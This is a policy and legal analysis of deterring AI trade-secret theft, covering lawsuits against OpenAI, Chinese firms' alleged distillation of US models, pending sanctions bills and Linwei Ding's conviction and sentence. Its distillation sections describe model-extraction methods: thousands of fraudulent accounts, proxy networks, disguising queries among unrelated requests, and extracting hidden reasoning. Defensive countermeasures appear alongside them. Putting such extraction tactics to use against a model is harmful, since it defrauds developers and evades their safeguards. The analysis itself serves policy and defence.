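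Investors and recruits do not appear to have punished OpenAI much so far. It was still aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in October, although Bloomberg thought Apple's suit had cast doubt on its plans to go public. About 400 Apple employees have moved to OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI denies the accusations and no court has upheld them. Recruits may in any case fear the legal consequences for themselves more than the firm's bad reputation, since a new employee may have to hand over a phone for forensic copying or become a defendant, as Liu did.

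### Knowledge, proof and time

A company can legally hire a competitor's employees to gain access to its methods. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026) that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is not illegal in California, but taking and using its documents would be a problem. In AI, what employees remember can be worth more than any files they could take. An engineer who tells new colleagues that a certain approach failed may save them months of work and may well be disclosing a trade secret, but the conversation leaves no written record.

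Even when there are stolen files, it is difficult to prove that a rival used them. With ordinary software, a plaintiff can sometimes find its own bugs in the rival's product. Beck Reed Riden argue that AI models lack such visible signs and that even their builders cannot explain how they work, so an outsider has little chance of tracing a particular ability to a stolen file.

The second part of that argument is a little too pessimistic. A company's own records would show whether its training program contains a competitor's code, so nobody needs to understand how the model works to establish that. The main difficulty is getting those records, because a plaintiff needs evidence of use to reach discovery, and most of that evidence is available only through discovery.

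Courts have sometimes accepted indirect evidence. In WeRide v. Huang (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and another former manager of taking its source code to a new competitor, AllRide. An expert testified that nobody could have independently developed what AllRide demonstrated ten weeks after one of the two had left. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where code taken from WeRide would need it. Judge Davila, who now has the Apple case, granted an injunction, and in 2020 he effectively decided the case against AllRide because it had destroyed evidence. The same inference is weaker for frontier AI, where several companies release better models every few months and a sudden improvement is not surprising.

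Even a plaintiff who can prove its whole case may win too late for a court order to matter. Li allegedly copied xAI's code in the summer of 2025. If the appeals court revived the case in 2027 and a jury found for xAI in mid-2028, three years would have passed. If efficiency kept improving at its historical rate, the methods in that code would by then need about 23 times as much computing power as the newest methods for the same performance. An order to stop using them would do OpenAI no harm. OpenAI would still owe damages, but that threat is weaker for a company that believes the next two years will decide who leads the industry.

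### Costs that arrive before the judgment

The usual reply to these objections is that a lawsuit can hurt the defendant long before anyone wins it. Apple got its enforceable promise from OpenAI 96 days after filing. xAI's lawsuit led to Li losing his job offer within weeks. Uber lost its star engineer three months after Waymo sued, and within the year it was answering questions in open court about matters that had little to do with lidar. Because this harm comes early, a company can't discount it as it would a verdict three years away.

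An injunction could be even worse. A developer earning a hypothetical $1 billion a month from a model built on stolen code would forgo $3 billion if a judge ordered it to withdraw the model for three months while it removed the code. That is far more than Uber paid. Judges are reluctant to order this on early evidence, as Alsup was, and they must weigh the harm to the defendant and the public. But a company's lawyers can't rule it out, and investors in a company about to go public would want to know about the risk.

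The reply holds for companies that take files and leave evidence. It mostly fails for the kind of company xAI's brief warns of, which hires the right people and is careful what it asks them. Such a company would probably never face discovery, let alone an injunction. The threat of liability still changes its behaviour by giving it good reason to reject a candidate who arrives with a drive full of code and to warn the others not to bring anything. This displacement, from stealing secrets to paying high salaries to people who know them, is fairly harmless, and for a company with OpenAI's money the salaries are the cheaper option.

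## Rival firms beyond the reach of the victim's courts

A Chinese AI developer with no staff, offices or money in the United States has little to fear from a lawsuit like Waymo's against Uber. An American court could rule against it, but no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce the judgment. Reach (r) is therefore close to zero for damages and injunctions. The firm still risks public exposure and penalties that don't require a court.

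The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is the best available test of how much those risks matter. American developers have publicly accused particular Chinese firms of it, and the US government has had most of 2026 to respond.

### The accusations and the denials

In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described large-scale attempts to extract their models' abilities by questioning them. Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The firms allegedly reached Claude through proxy services, which run networks of accounts and sell access to them. One network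 ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to make it harder to spot.

By September, Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (Zhipu). That is about 12 times the February figure, but Anthropic named different firms in the two counts and may have become better at detecting such exchanges.

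The NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations the same month. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms (the five above and StepFun) and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

The advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake is a reason to want the evidence published before anyone imposes penalties based on it, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek.

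Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that its Kimi K3 model's gains came from changes in architecture, not from distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Beijing has also rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to contain Chinese AI. The article also mentions the counter-charge that American developers trained their own models on pirated books and scraped web pages. The South China Morning Post has claimed that an American company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. However, Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it without a false account.

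Publicity does not seem to have deterred the accused firms. Anthropic named Moonshot in February, yet the campaign that OpenAI partly linked to people associated with Moonshot began on 1 July. If OpenAI is right about who they were, five months of bad press had not harmed the firm enough to prevent the campaign.

### Theft, fraud or breach of contract

Distillation itself is legal, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model against the owner's terms of service. Those terms are a contract, and the usual remedy for breaking one is a civil suit, which a firm in Beijing can ignore.

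Distillation is much less clearly theft of a trade secret. A developer sends its model's answers to anyone who pays, so it can hardly call them secret, and American law allows reverse engineering. The developer can reply that opening thousands of accounts under false names is misrepresentation, which the law counts as an improper way to acquire a secret. Its claim is stronger for the hidden reasoning that a model produces before it answers, because customers are not supposed to see it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March 2026 memo from an American think tank, argues that the extracted abilities taken together may qualify as a trade secret, but concedes that this would be a novel reading of the law. The same doubt applies to sanctions under PAIPA, which require theft of a trade secret.

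Computer-fraud law may fit better. Just Security considers it the more direct route because the distillers deliberately used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. But this theory depends on how the distillers gained access and doesn't cover the copying itself. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers have also been purchasing logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. A firm that trains on such logs may never have defrauded the developer.

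Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, doubts that either body of law is enough against industrial-scale extraction. No court appears to have decided the question for such a campaign. Even a clear ruling would change little for the accused firms while their engineers stay in China.

### Penalties that need no court

The White House first acted on 23 April 2026 with NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office. In it, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He committed the administration to sharing information with developers, helping them coordinate and developing best practices with them. On punishment, he promised only to "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable". IAPS pointed out in a follow-up memo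 that he had named no legal power the government would use and no plan for enforcement.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House of Representatives a week earlier, is more specific. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's abilities to build or improve another model, by getting around access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the pattern of questions, for example if many accounts concentrated on the same ability while a competing model was in development. The procedure would run as follows:

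1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department (originally the State Department) identifies the foreign attackers and the businesses that supply them with accounts.
2. The government publishes a list of those that attacked in the past year.
3. Within 210 days, a committee of government agencies votes on adding firms to the Entity List.
4. The President may block the property of any firm identified.

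As introduced, U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) limits the compulsory vote in the third step to attacks that take place after the first assessment is finished. A firm that stopped by then would avoid the vote, although the President could still sanction it for earlier attacks. This gives firms a reason to stop, but also about six months to distil as much as they can first.

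Maldonado objects that the definition relies on private contracts, which vary between companies and often forbid harmless conduct. Read literally, the definition would cover a hobbyist in Munich who trains a small model on a chatbot's answers against the provider's terms. She would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, because much of that evidence would come from the developers who made the accusations.

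The Senate has its own bill, the BLADE Act. It would direct the executive branch to expose foreign distillers publicly, and would authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them, according to *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026).

Neither penalty depends on the bills, however. The Commerce Department can put a firm on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the firm acts against American security or foreign policy interests. Officials then refuse licences to export to the firm by default. Blocking sanctions go further. They freeze whatever the firm owns in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it, and the President could order them under existing emergency powers.

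| Penalty | What the firm loses | How it might limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Some foreign partners and goodwill | Sell to customers who don't mind |
| Entity List | Legal purchases of American chips, software and equipment | Rent chips abroad, or buy through a new subsidiary |
| Blocking sanctions on engineers or proxy operators | Their American assets and business | Replace them |
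| Blocking sanctions on the firm | American payments, cloud services and customers | Operate entirely outside the American economy |

Blocking sanctions can hurt a firm with no American assets because Washington can threaten its suppliers, which usually have American customers and bank accounts. Just Security proposes making cloud companies in third countries choose between serving a sanctioned developer and risking sanctions themselves.

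The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu kept releasing models, and the three agencies say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Because Zhipu was not listed for distillation, this does not show that listing a firm for distillation would fail. But the government cannot threaten Zhipu with a list it is already on, and would have to use a heavier penalty.

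### No law and no penalty so far

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to none on 22 April. A month later the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put its cost at $35 million up to 2031, which is not much of an obstacle. But in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. The BLADE Act does not appear to have advanced since it was introduced on 5 August.

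The House bill's best chance was the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills on chips and chip-making equipment. She mentions neither distillation bill, but the defence bill's final text had not yet come out, so it could still include one of them.

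Washington also does not appear to have penalised any firm for distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no Entity List action on these grounds as of mid-October. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the list in November, but the reason was suspected diversion of advanced chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

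### Why a costly threat deters less

Reuters reported in June 2026 that the US government was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to avoid escalation. In July the Treasury Secretary said sanctions were an option. A Chinese executive who knew of both would have had good reason to give the June report more weight.

The government gains from punishing a distiller only if the punishment prevents later copying, and it must weigh that gain against any Chinese retaliation. Suppose that listing one developer would save American companies $2 billion in future losses, and that Chinese retaliation would cost the American economy $6 billion (both figures are invented). Listing is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below one third. If Beijing can convince Washington that the chance is higher, the developer is safe from listing, however much a listing would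 have hurt it. For penalties that need no court, r mostly measures the government's willingness to punish.

China can make such a threat because it controls minerals that American industry needs. Just Security cites research finding that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain most from sanctions on their imitators and have little business in China to lose, but manufacturers that need rare-earth magnets could lose a lot. A government has to consider both groups. China's position gives the accused developers a kind of protection that they don't pay for and could never have arranged themselves.

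Even so, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* makes a serious case for leaving the President a choice. It argues that discretion creates leverage because a President can postpone a penalty, attach conditions to it or use it in negotiations, while a mandatory penalty rules out all of that. This is right if the firms believe that a President who gets nothing in return will impose the penalty. After months of accusations without a single penalty, they may reasonably conclude that a President with a choice won't act. A mandatory penalty would be more credible, but it could force the government into a trade dispute at a bad moment, and Beijing might test whether the government would go through with it.

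A smaller penalty might deter firms more than either. For example, a 50 per cent chance of a sanction costing a firm $100 million has an expected cost of $50 million, while a 2 per cent chance of one costing $2 billion has an expected cost of $40 million. Sanctions on proxy operators, or on the engineers who ran a campaign, are probably smaller but more likely to be imposed, since China has less reason to retaliate on their behalf. Firms would also take Washington's next threat more seriously once it had carried one out despite some harm to itself.

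Washington's reluctance also has limits. On 19 November the Commerce Department brought in a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad, even though it hurt Nvidia and its customers as well as China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, far fewer than a frontier developer uses.

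This rule may hurt some developers more than the Entity List does. But it cannot deter distillation, because it applies according to where a firm is headquartered. A developer would face the same restrictions whether it closed its false accounts or opened more. The rule may make distillation more attractive, since a firm short of chips has more reason to save on research, although large-scale distillation also takes a lot of computing power.

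### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The accused firms started to slow down in late November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, describes problems at two of them. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027, about a year after Kimi K3, twice the company's usual interval.

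It would be tempting to read this as proof that American pressure works, but the sources give different causes for different parts of the delay:

| Reported effect | Cause given | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses its November date | Partly, better safeguards against distillation | Denial |
| GLM-5.5 may slip to early 2027 or later | The chip rule | Export control, regardless of conduct |
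| Moonshot's development slows | Better safeguards against distillation | Denial |
| Kimi K4 may slip to mid-2027 | Loss of overseas computing power, if it is complete | Export control, regardless of conduct |

None of the sources mentions fear of sanctions or of the Entity List. The chip rule is also unlikely to have caused the missed November date, since it had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report. Data centres already serving Chinese companies had 90 days to get a licence, so most of the rule's effects were still to come.

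Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the American broadcaster VOA that cutting off distilled data takes effect sooner than restricting computing power. Distilled data is most useful in post-training, the stage that refines a finished model for particular tasks, so its loss soon delays updates. Restrictions on computing power affect pretraining, the much larger run that gives a new model its basic abilities.

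The safeguards are ordinary deterrence by denial. According to Zhou, for example, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a trick that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that they collect worse training data. This lowers the gain from copying (G in the earlier formula) and works equally well against a firm that no authority can punish.

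One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta because data from OpenAI and Anthropic had become so hard to get. If that is true, safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have shifted some of the copying to their competitors. The claim is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's denials, although those concerned Kimi K3 and not its current work.

### Dependence on foreign chips, customers and capital

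The same sanction would hurt some of the six accused firms more than others. Moonshot rents the computers it trains its models on and prefers overseas providers. It reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and is now looking for capacity in Europe. Alibaba also relies heavily on data centres abroad, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, and it has much else to lose, including an American stock market listing and a large international business. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use Chinese chips.

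DeepSeek is only partly independent. A senior American official said in February that the company had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. But a firm that gets its chips illegally has no legal supply to lose when Washington lists it. Smugglers may charge it more, but the export controls had already caused that increase.

In a hypothetical case, two developers would each save $200 million by distilling a competitor's model. Sanctions would cost the first $3 billion because it rents foreign chips, sells abroad and has American investors. They would cost the second only $100 million because it trains on Chinese chips, sells at home and raises its money there. The first would stop distilling if it put the chance of sanctions above about 7 per cent. The second would continue even if sanctions were certain, because it would still be $100 million better off.

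A developer can also move from the first position towards the second. Chan expects the new chip rule to widen the gap between Chinese and American models in the short term but to make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Triolo thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If they can, Washington will have much less leverage over Chinese developers.

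Until then, the Commerce Department could use the chip rule to discourage distillation. Some data centre operators that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case. They could approve computing power for developers that have verifiably stopped distilling and refuse it to the rest, which would give Moonshot a strong reason to stop. The department has not publicly suggested that it plans to do this.

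## Imprisonment: what individual insiders risk

An insider at an American AI developer isn't protected by distance, as Moonshot's engineers are. The police can easily find out where he lives, and they can usually tell from access logs whose account copied the files, so both reach (r) and attribution (a) are high.

Exposure alone (E) can end an insider's career, and a foreign engineer also risks losing his right to stay in the United States. If he has an H-1B, the usual American work visa for skilled foreigners, he generally has 60 days after losing his job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A green card gives permanent residence that doesn't depend on a job, but he can lose it if he is convicted of a crime.

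### How a loss in dollars becomes a term in months

An individual faces up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine for each count of trade-secret theft, and up to 15 years and $5 million for each count of economic espionage (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Sentences for several counts usually run at the same time, so seven counts of theft do not usually add up to 70 years.

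Judges rarely come near the maximum. They start from the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which are advisory and give every offence a level. Trade-secret theft starts at level 6, and the judge adds levels for the victim's actual loss or the loss the thief intended, whichever is greater. The level and the offender's criminal record then give a range in months. For a first offender, the tables in force in the summer of 2026 worked like this:

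| Loss | Levels added | Total level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 0 | 6 | 0–6 |
| More than $150,000 | 10 | 16 | 21–27 |
| More than $1.5 million | 16 | 22 | 41–51 |
| More than $25 million | 22 | 28 | 78–97 |
| More than $65 million | 24 | 30 | 97–121 |

Other factors, such as abusing a position of trust or pleading guilty, also raise or lower the level, but the loss usually matters most. The prosecution and defence sometimes agree on the amount. In the case of Liming Li, who pleaded guilty in California in February 2025, they agreed on about $206,582, according to his lawyers' *Sentencing Memorandum* (2025). A loss of that size adds ten levels.

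AI secrets are hard to value in this way. The guidelines let a judge consider what the information cost to develop. If a judge counted the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, a thief who took its weights would face eight to ten years. The defense would argue that OpenAI still had the model and had lost nothing. If the judge agreed, the range would fall to six months at most. The law leaves a lot of room between those two valuations, and Linwei Ding's sentence depended on how the loss was valued.

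### How Ding copied Google's files

Ding came to California from China in 2010 to study, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. At Google he worked on the technology that lets thousands of AI chips work as one supercomputer. The Wire China gives the fullest account of what he did next.

From May 2022 he pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software looked for. By the following spring he had uploaded 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets in 2,425 of those pages. The secrets concerned Google's own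 AI chips, its network cards and the software that coordinates them.

In June 2022 a Beijing start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. He later left it to found his own company, Zhisuan. When he applied to a start-up programme in Beijing, prosecutors said, he named a Google vice-president he had never met as a referee and gave an email address that he controlled. He also downloaded a voice-changing program the day before the referee was due to take a call. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that Zhisuan could replicate and improve Google's platform, while an intern in California was swiping his badge for him so that he seemed to be in the office.

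Google's systems log about six million uploads and downloads a day, and for a year and a half they raised no alarm that stopped Ding. On 8 December 2023 a company investigator asked him about 66 files on a video call, which he took in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later somebody outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing.

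By then he was back in California for a short visit, though he had written to a colleague that autumn that he wouldn't dare return to the US for some time. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, but the FBI broke down his door on 6 January and took his passport. If the tip had come ten days later, he would have been in China, and the United States could have charged him but probably not tried him.

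### Theft without espionage

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The jury deliberated for less than three hours and "delivered a clear message", according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that American officials presented the verdict as the country's first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

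The seven espionage convictions stood for less than seven months. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria had refused to dismiss those counts before trial, holding that the law does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. But prosecutors still had to prove that Ding, when he stole, intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit.

The prosecutors' evidence of Ding's intent came from months after the theft they had described to the jury, which ended in April 2023. He met state-owned companies that autumn and applied around December for a Shanghai talent programme, promising to help China build world-class computing capacity. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

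Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the same files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting those state companies. The judge replied that they had never told the jury this download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed that "with a few sentences".

Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand. He found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

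The ruling shows that an insider can avoid the heavier charge unintentionally. If he copies files to further his own career and looks for a state customer a year later, prosecutors may be able to prove only theft. In future cases they can also charge the later download or transfer, but the 15-year maximum will still be a risk mostly for people who were already dealing with a government when they stole.

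### Twelve months less a day

Prosecutors asked for 70 months, partly to deter others in Silicon Valley. The probation office recommended six months at most, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and argued that the correct range was zero to six months, because Google had lost nothing and prosecutors could not show that Ding meant to cause a loss (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). They could cite the judge, who had found that Ding never used the documents to build a product. In his August ruling, the judge had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

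On 1 September Chhabria described the same conduct as a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint. He considered zero to six months too little to reflect the seriousness of the crime or to deter others, and imposed 12 months less a day with two years of supervised release. Ding also has to pay Google about $189,000. Mint and NDTV Profit, which both rely on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, report a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

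Ding's sentence may have been set at 364 days, one day short of a year, to help him stay in the country. Under American immigration law, a theft offence with a term of at least one year is an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation close to automatic. He could still be deported on other grounds. But the shorter sentence could keep him in prison longer than a term of a year and a day would have. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off per year for good behaviour, but only on terms longer than a year. With a year and a day, Ding could have earned his release after about 312 days. He may now serve all 364, unless the prison service moves him to a halfway house or home confinement first.

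The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report on October's sanctions against Zhisuan and its backers. Ding is appealing his conviction. To win, prosecutors must persuade the appeals court that a reasonable jury could have found the necessary intent. If they succeed, the court can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial, and a judge would have to sentence Ding again. He may have served his year before the court rules.

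### Other engineers' sentences

Ding's term looks mild next to the 70 months that prosecutors wanted, but not next to the sentences other Silicon Valley engineers have received. In 2013 a judge sentenced an engineer named Zhang to three months for taking chip secrets from Marvell Semiconductor, and hoped the sentence would carry a "strong deterrent message", according to the U.S. Justice Department (2013). Peter Kim, who stole secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, got eight months. Anthony Levandowski, the engineer in Waymo's dispute with Uber, got 18 months.

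| Offender | Secrets | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google (September 2026) | AI supercomputers | 12 months less a day, after a trial |
| Guy Galanti, Green Technology Investments (June 2026) | Testing machine for glass chip wafers | Time served, about nine and a half months, after a guilty plea |
| Chenguang Gong, Californian research company (2025) | Missile detection for the US government | 46 months, after a guilty plea |
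| Former Samsung manager, South Korea (February 2025) | Memory chips | Seven years at first instance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* describes how Galanti, a senior manager in Arizona, sent photos and software to the operator of a Taiwanese competitor and the two men created false invoices to hide payments. Galanti had been in custody since his arrest and was freed at sentencing, with three years of supervised release. Gong's sentence was nearly four times as long as Ding's. According to the U.S. Justice Department, Gong transferred more than 3,600 files, some of them on technology that helps American fighter planes evade missiles, and had to pay a $100,000 fine. Peter Williams, who sold hacking tools from an American defence contractor to a Russian broker, was sentenced to more than seven years.

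Courts in Asia can be much harsher. The Samsung manager passed memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese competitor. In Taiwan, prosecutors asked in August 2025 for prison terms of 14, nine and seven years for three current or former engineers of the chipmaker TSMC, whom they accused of taking secrets of its most advanced process. Prosecutors' requests are a poor guide to actual sentences, as Ding's case shows, but engineers in Taiwan can infer from them that their government regards such theft as close to treason.

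These cases are too few to give a reliable average, and most thefts never reach a court. But secrets with military uses and thefts that visibly made money seem to lead to long American sentences. Walter Liew, whose contracts for DuPont's pigment technology were worth about $28 million, got 15 years. If Ding had raised the money he was looking for, a judge would have had a figure to use in the sentencing guidelines.

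Some defendants also go free. On 3 December 2026, a New York jury quickly acquitted a trader accused of stealing his former employer's code (Brush, 2026, *Quant Trader Acquitted Of Stealing Lucrative Trade Secrets*). An insider's r is therefore below 1, though well above that of a hacker in Moscow.

### Becker's model

Whether 70 months would have deterred other engineers more than 12 is a question about crime in general. The economist Gary Becker gave it its standard form in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He assumed that an offender compares the prospects of a crime with those of staying honest, like anyone else choosing under risk. If Y is the offender's income when the crime succeeds, f the punishment expressed in money, and q the chance of suffering it, the expected satisfaction from the crime is

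EU = q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y),

where U is the satisfaction that a given income brings. Somebody commits the crime if EU is higher than the satisfaction from an honest life. In this model a government can save on police by catching few offenders and punishing them very heavily. The formula for the expected cost C uses the same idea, but simplifies it by treating every dollar lost as equally painful.

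Becker also worked out when certainty deters more than severity. Raising q by 1 per cent lowers EU by 1 per cent of

q × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)],

while raising f by 1 per cent lowers it by about 1 per cent of

q × f × U′(Y − f),

where U′ is the satisfaction from one more dollar. If U′ is the same at every income, the two effects are equal. Certainty matters more only if an extra dollar is worth more to the offender when he is rich than when he is poor, which describes someone who enjoys gambling. For cautious people, longer sentences should work better than more arrests.

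### What the evidence says about certainty and severity

Studies of real offenders mostly find the opposite of what the model predicts for cautious people. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents enough crime to justify the cost, but substantial evidence that a higher chance of being caught prevents crime. Much of the evidence on the chance of being caught comes from experiments in which police concentrated patrols on the streets with the most crime. On severity, Lee and McCrary used Florida arrest records to show that young offenders' offending fell by only about 2 per cent when they turned 18 and faced adult penalties.

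Nagin breaks the certainty of punishment into the chances of arrest, charge, conviction and prison, and the good evidence concerns arrest. His review therefore supports catching more engineers who steal, but not sending every convicted engineer to prison for a short time.

Offenders may respond more to the chance of arrest than to the length of the sentence because they like risk, as Becker suggested, but impatience is a simpler explanation. Suppose each year in prison is equally bad and an offender discounts the future at 30 per cent a year. Five years in prison then seem as bad as 2.4 years served immediately, and ten years as bad as 3.1. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten therefore raises the expected penalty, as the offender sees it, by only 27 per cent, whereas doubling the chance of arrest doubles it. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, doubling the sentence would raise it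 by 62 per cent.

Engineers differ from the street offenders in these studies, who are mostly young men. Many of those offenders decide to commit a crime within minutes, some while drunk, whereas Ding copied files for nearly a year. Someone who plans that far ahead probably gives more weight to the future, so a long sentence should frighten him more than a street robber. The research on business crime is thinner. A 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues found little evidence that the law alone deters corporate offenders, and somewhat better results for inspections and for several measures used together.

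Engineers also can't see whether anyone is reading the logs of their activity. If a company wants its monitoring to deter as well as detect, it has to tell employees that the monitoring exists. Telling them exactly how it works would be unwise, since Ding's method happened to avoid what Google's software was set up to detect.

The biggest difference is how much an engineer loses without going to prison at all. An invented example uses the chances assumed earlier for an insider (0.6 for detection, 0.9 for attribution and 0.8 for reach). Being exposed costs him $3 million in lost career, and a year in prison is as bad for him as losing another $1 million. His expected cost is then

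C = 0.6 × 0.9 × (3 + 0.8 × 1) = about $2.05 million.

| Change | Expected cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.05 million | |
| Two years in prison instead of one | $2.48 million | 21% |
| Detection rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | $3.08 million | 50% |
| Ten years in prison, without discounting | $5.94 million | 189% |

Even if no judge sent him to prison, the expected cost would be $1.62 million. Ding's lawyers argued similarly that he would "never again hold a position of trust at a technology company" and that this and the publicity were enough to deter others. Chhabria disagreed. The argument fits a well-paid engineer better than a modestly paid contractor, for whom prison makes up much more of the expected cost.

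The last row also shows how a highly publicised sentence can weaken deterrence by revealing the gap between maximum and actual terms. An engineer who expected the ten-year maximum and then read about Ding's sentence would cut his estimate of C by almost two thirds. Judges almost never impose the maximum, and few people who think carefully about a theft would have expected it. But the Justice Department publicised Ding's indictment widely, with statements from the attorney general and the head of the FBI, so many of the engineers who heard of the charges will also have heard how the case ended.

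### Four motives

These numbers are for an insider who wants to keep his career and stay out of prison. Not every insider does, and the same law can have very different deterrent effects on people with the same job and access.

| Insider | What changes in the decision | Expected cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money | The gain (G) depends on the buyer | $2.05 million |
| Means to emigrate first | r and E fall once he has left | $0.88 million |
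| Leaks on principle | E becomes a benefit | Minus $0.38 million |
| Acts under a foreign service's threats | Refusing has a cost of its own | $2.05 million, but the threat may outweigh it |

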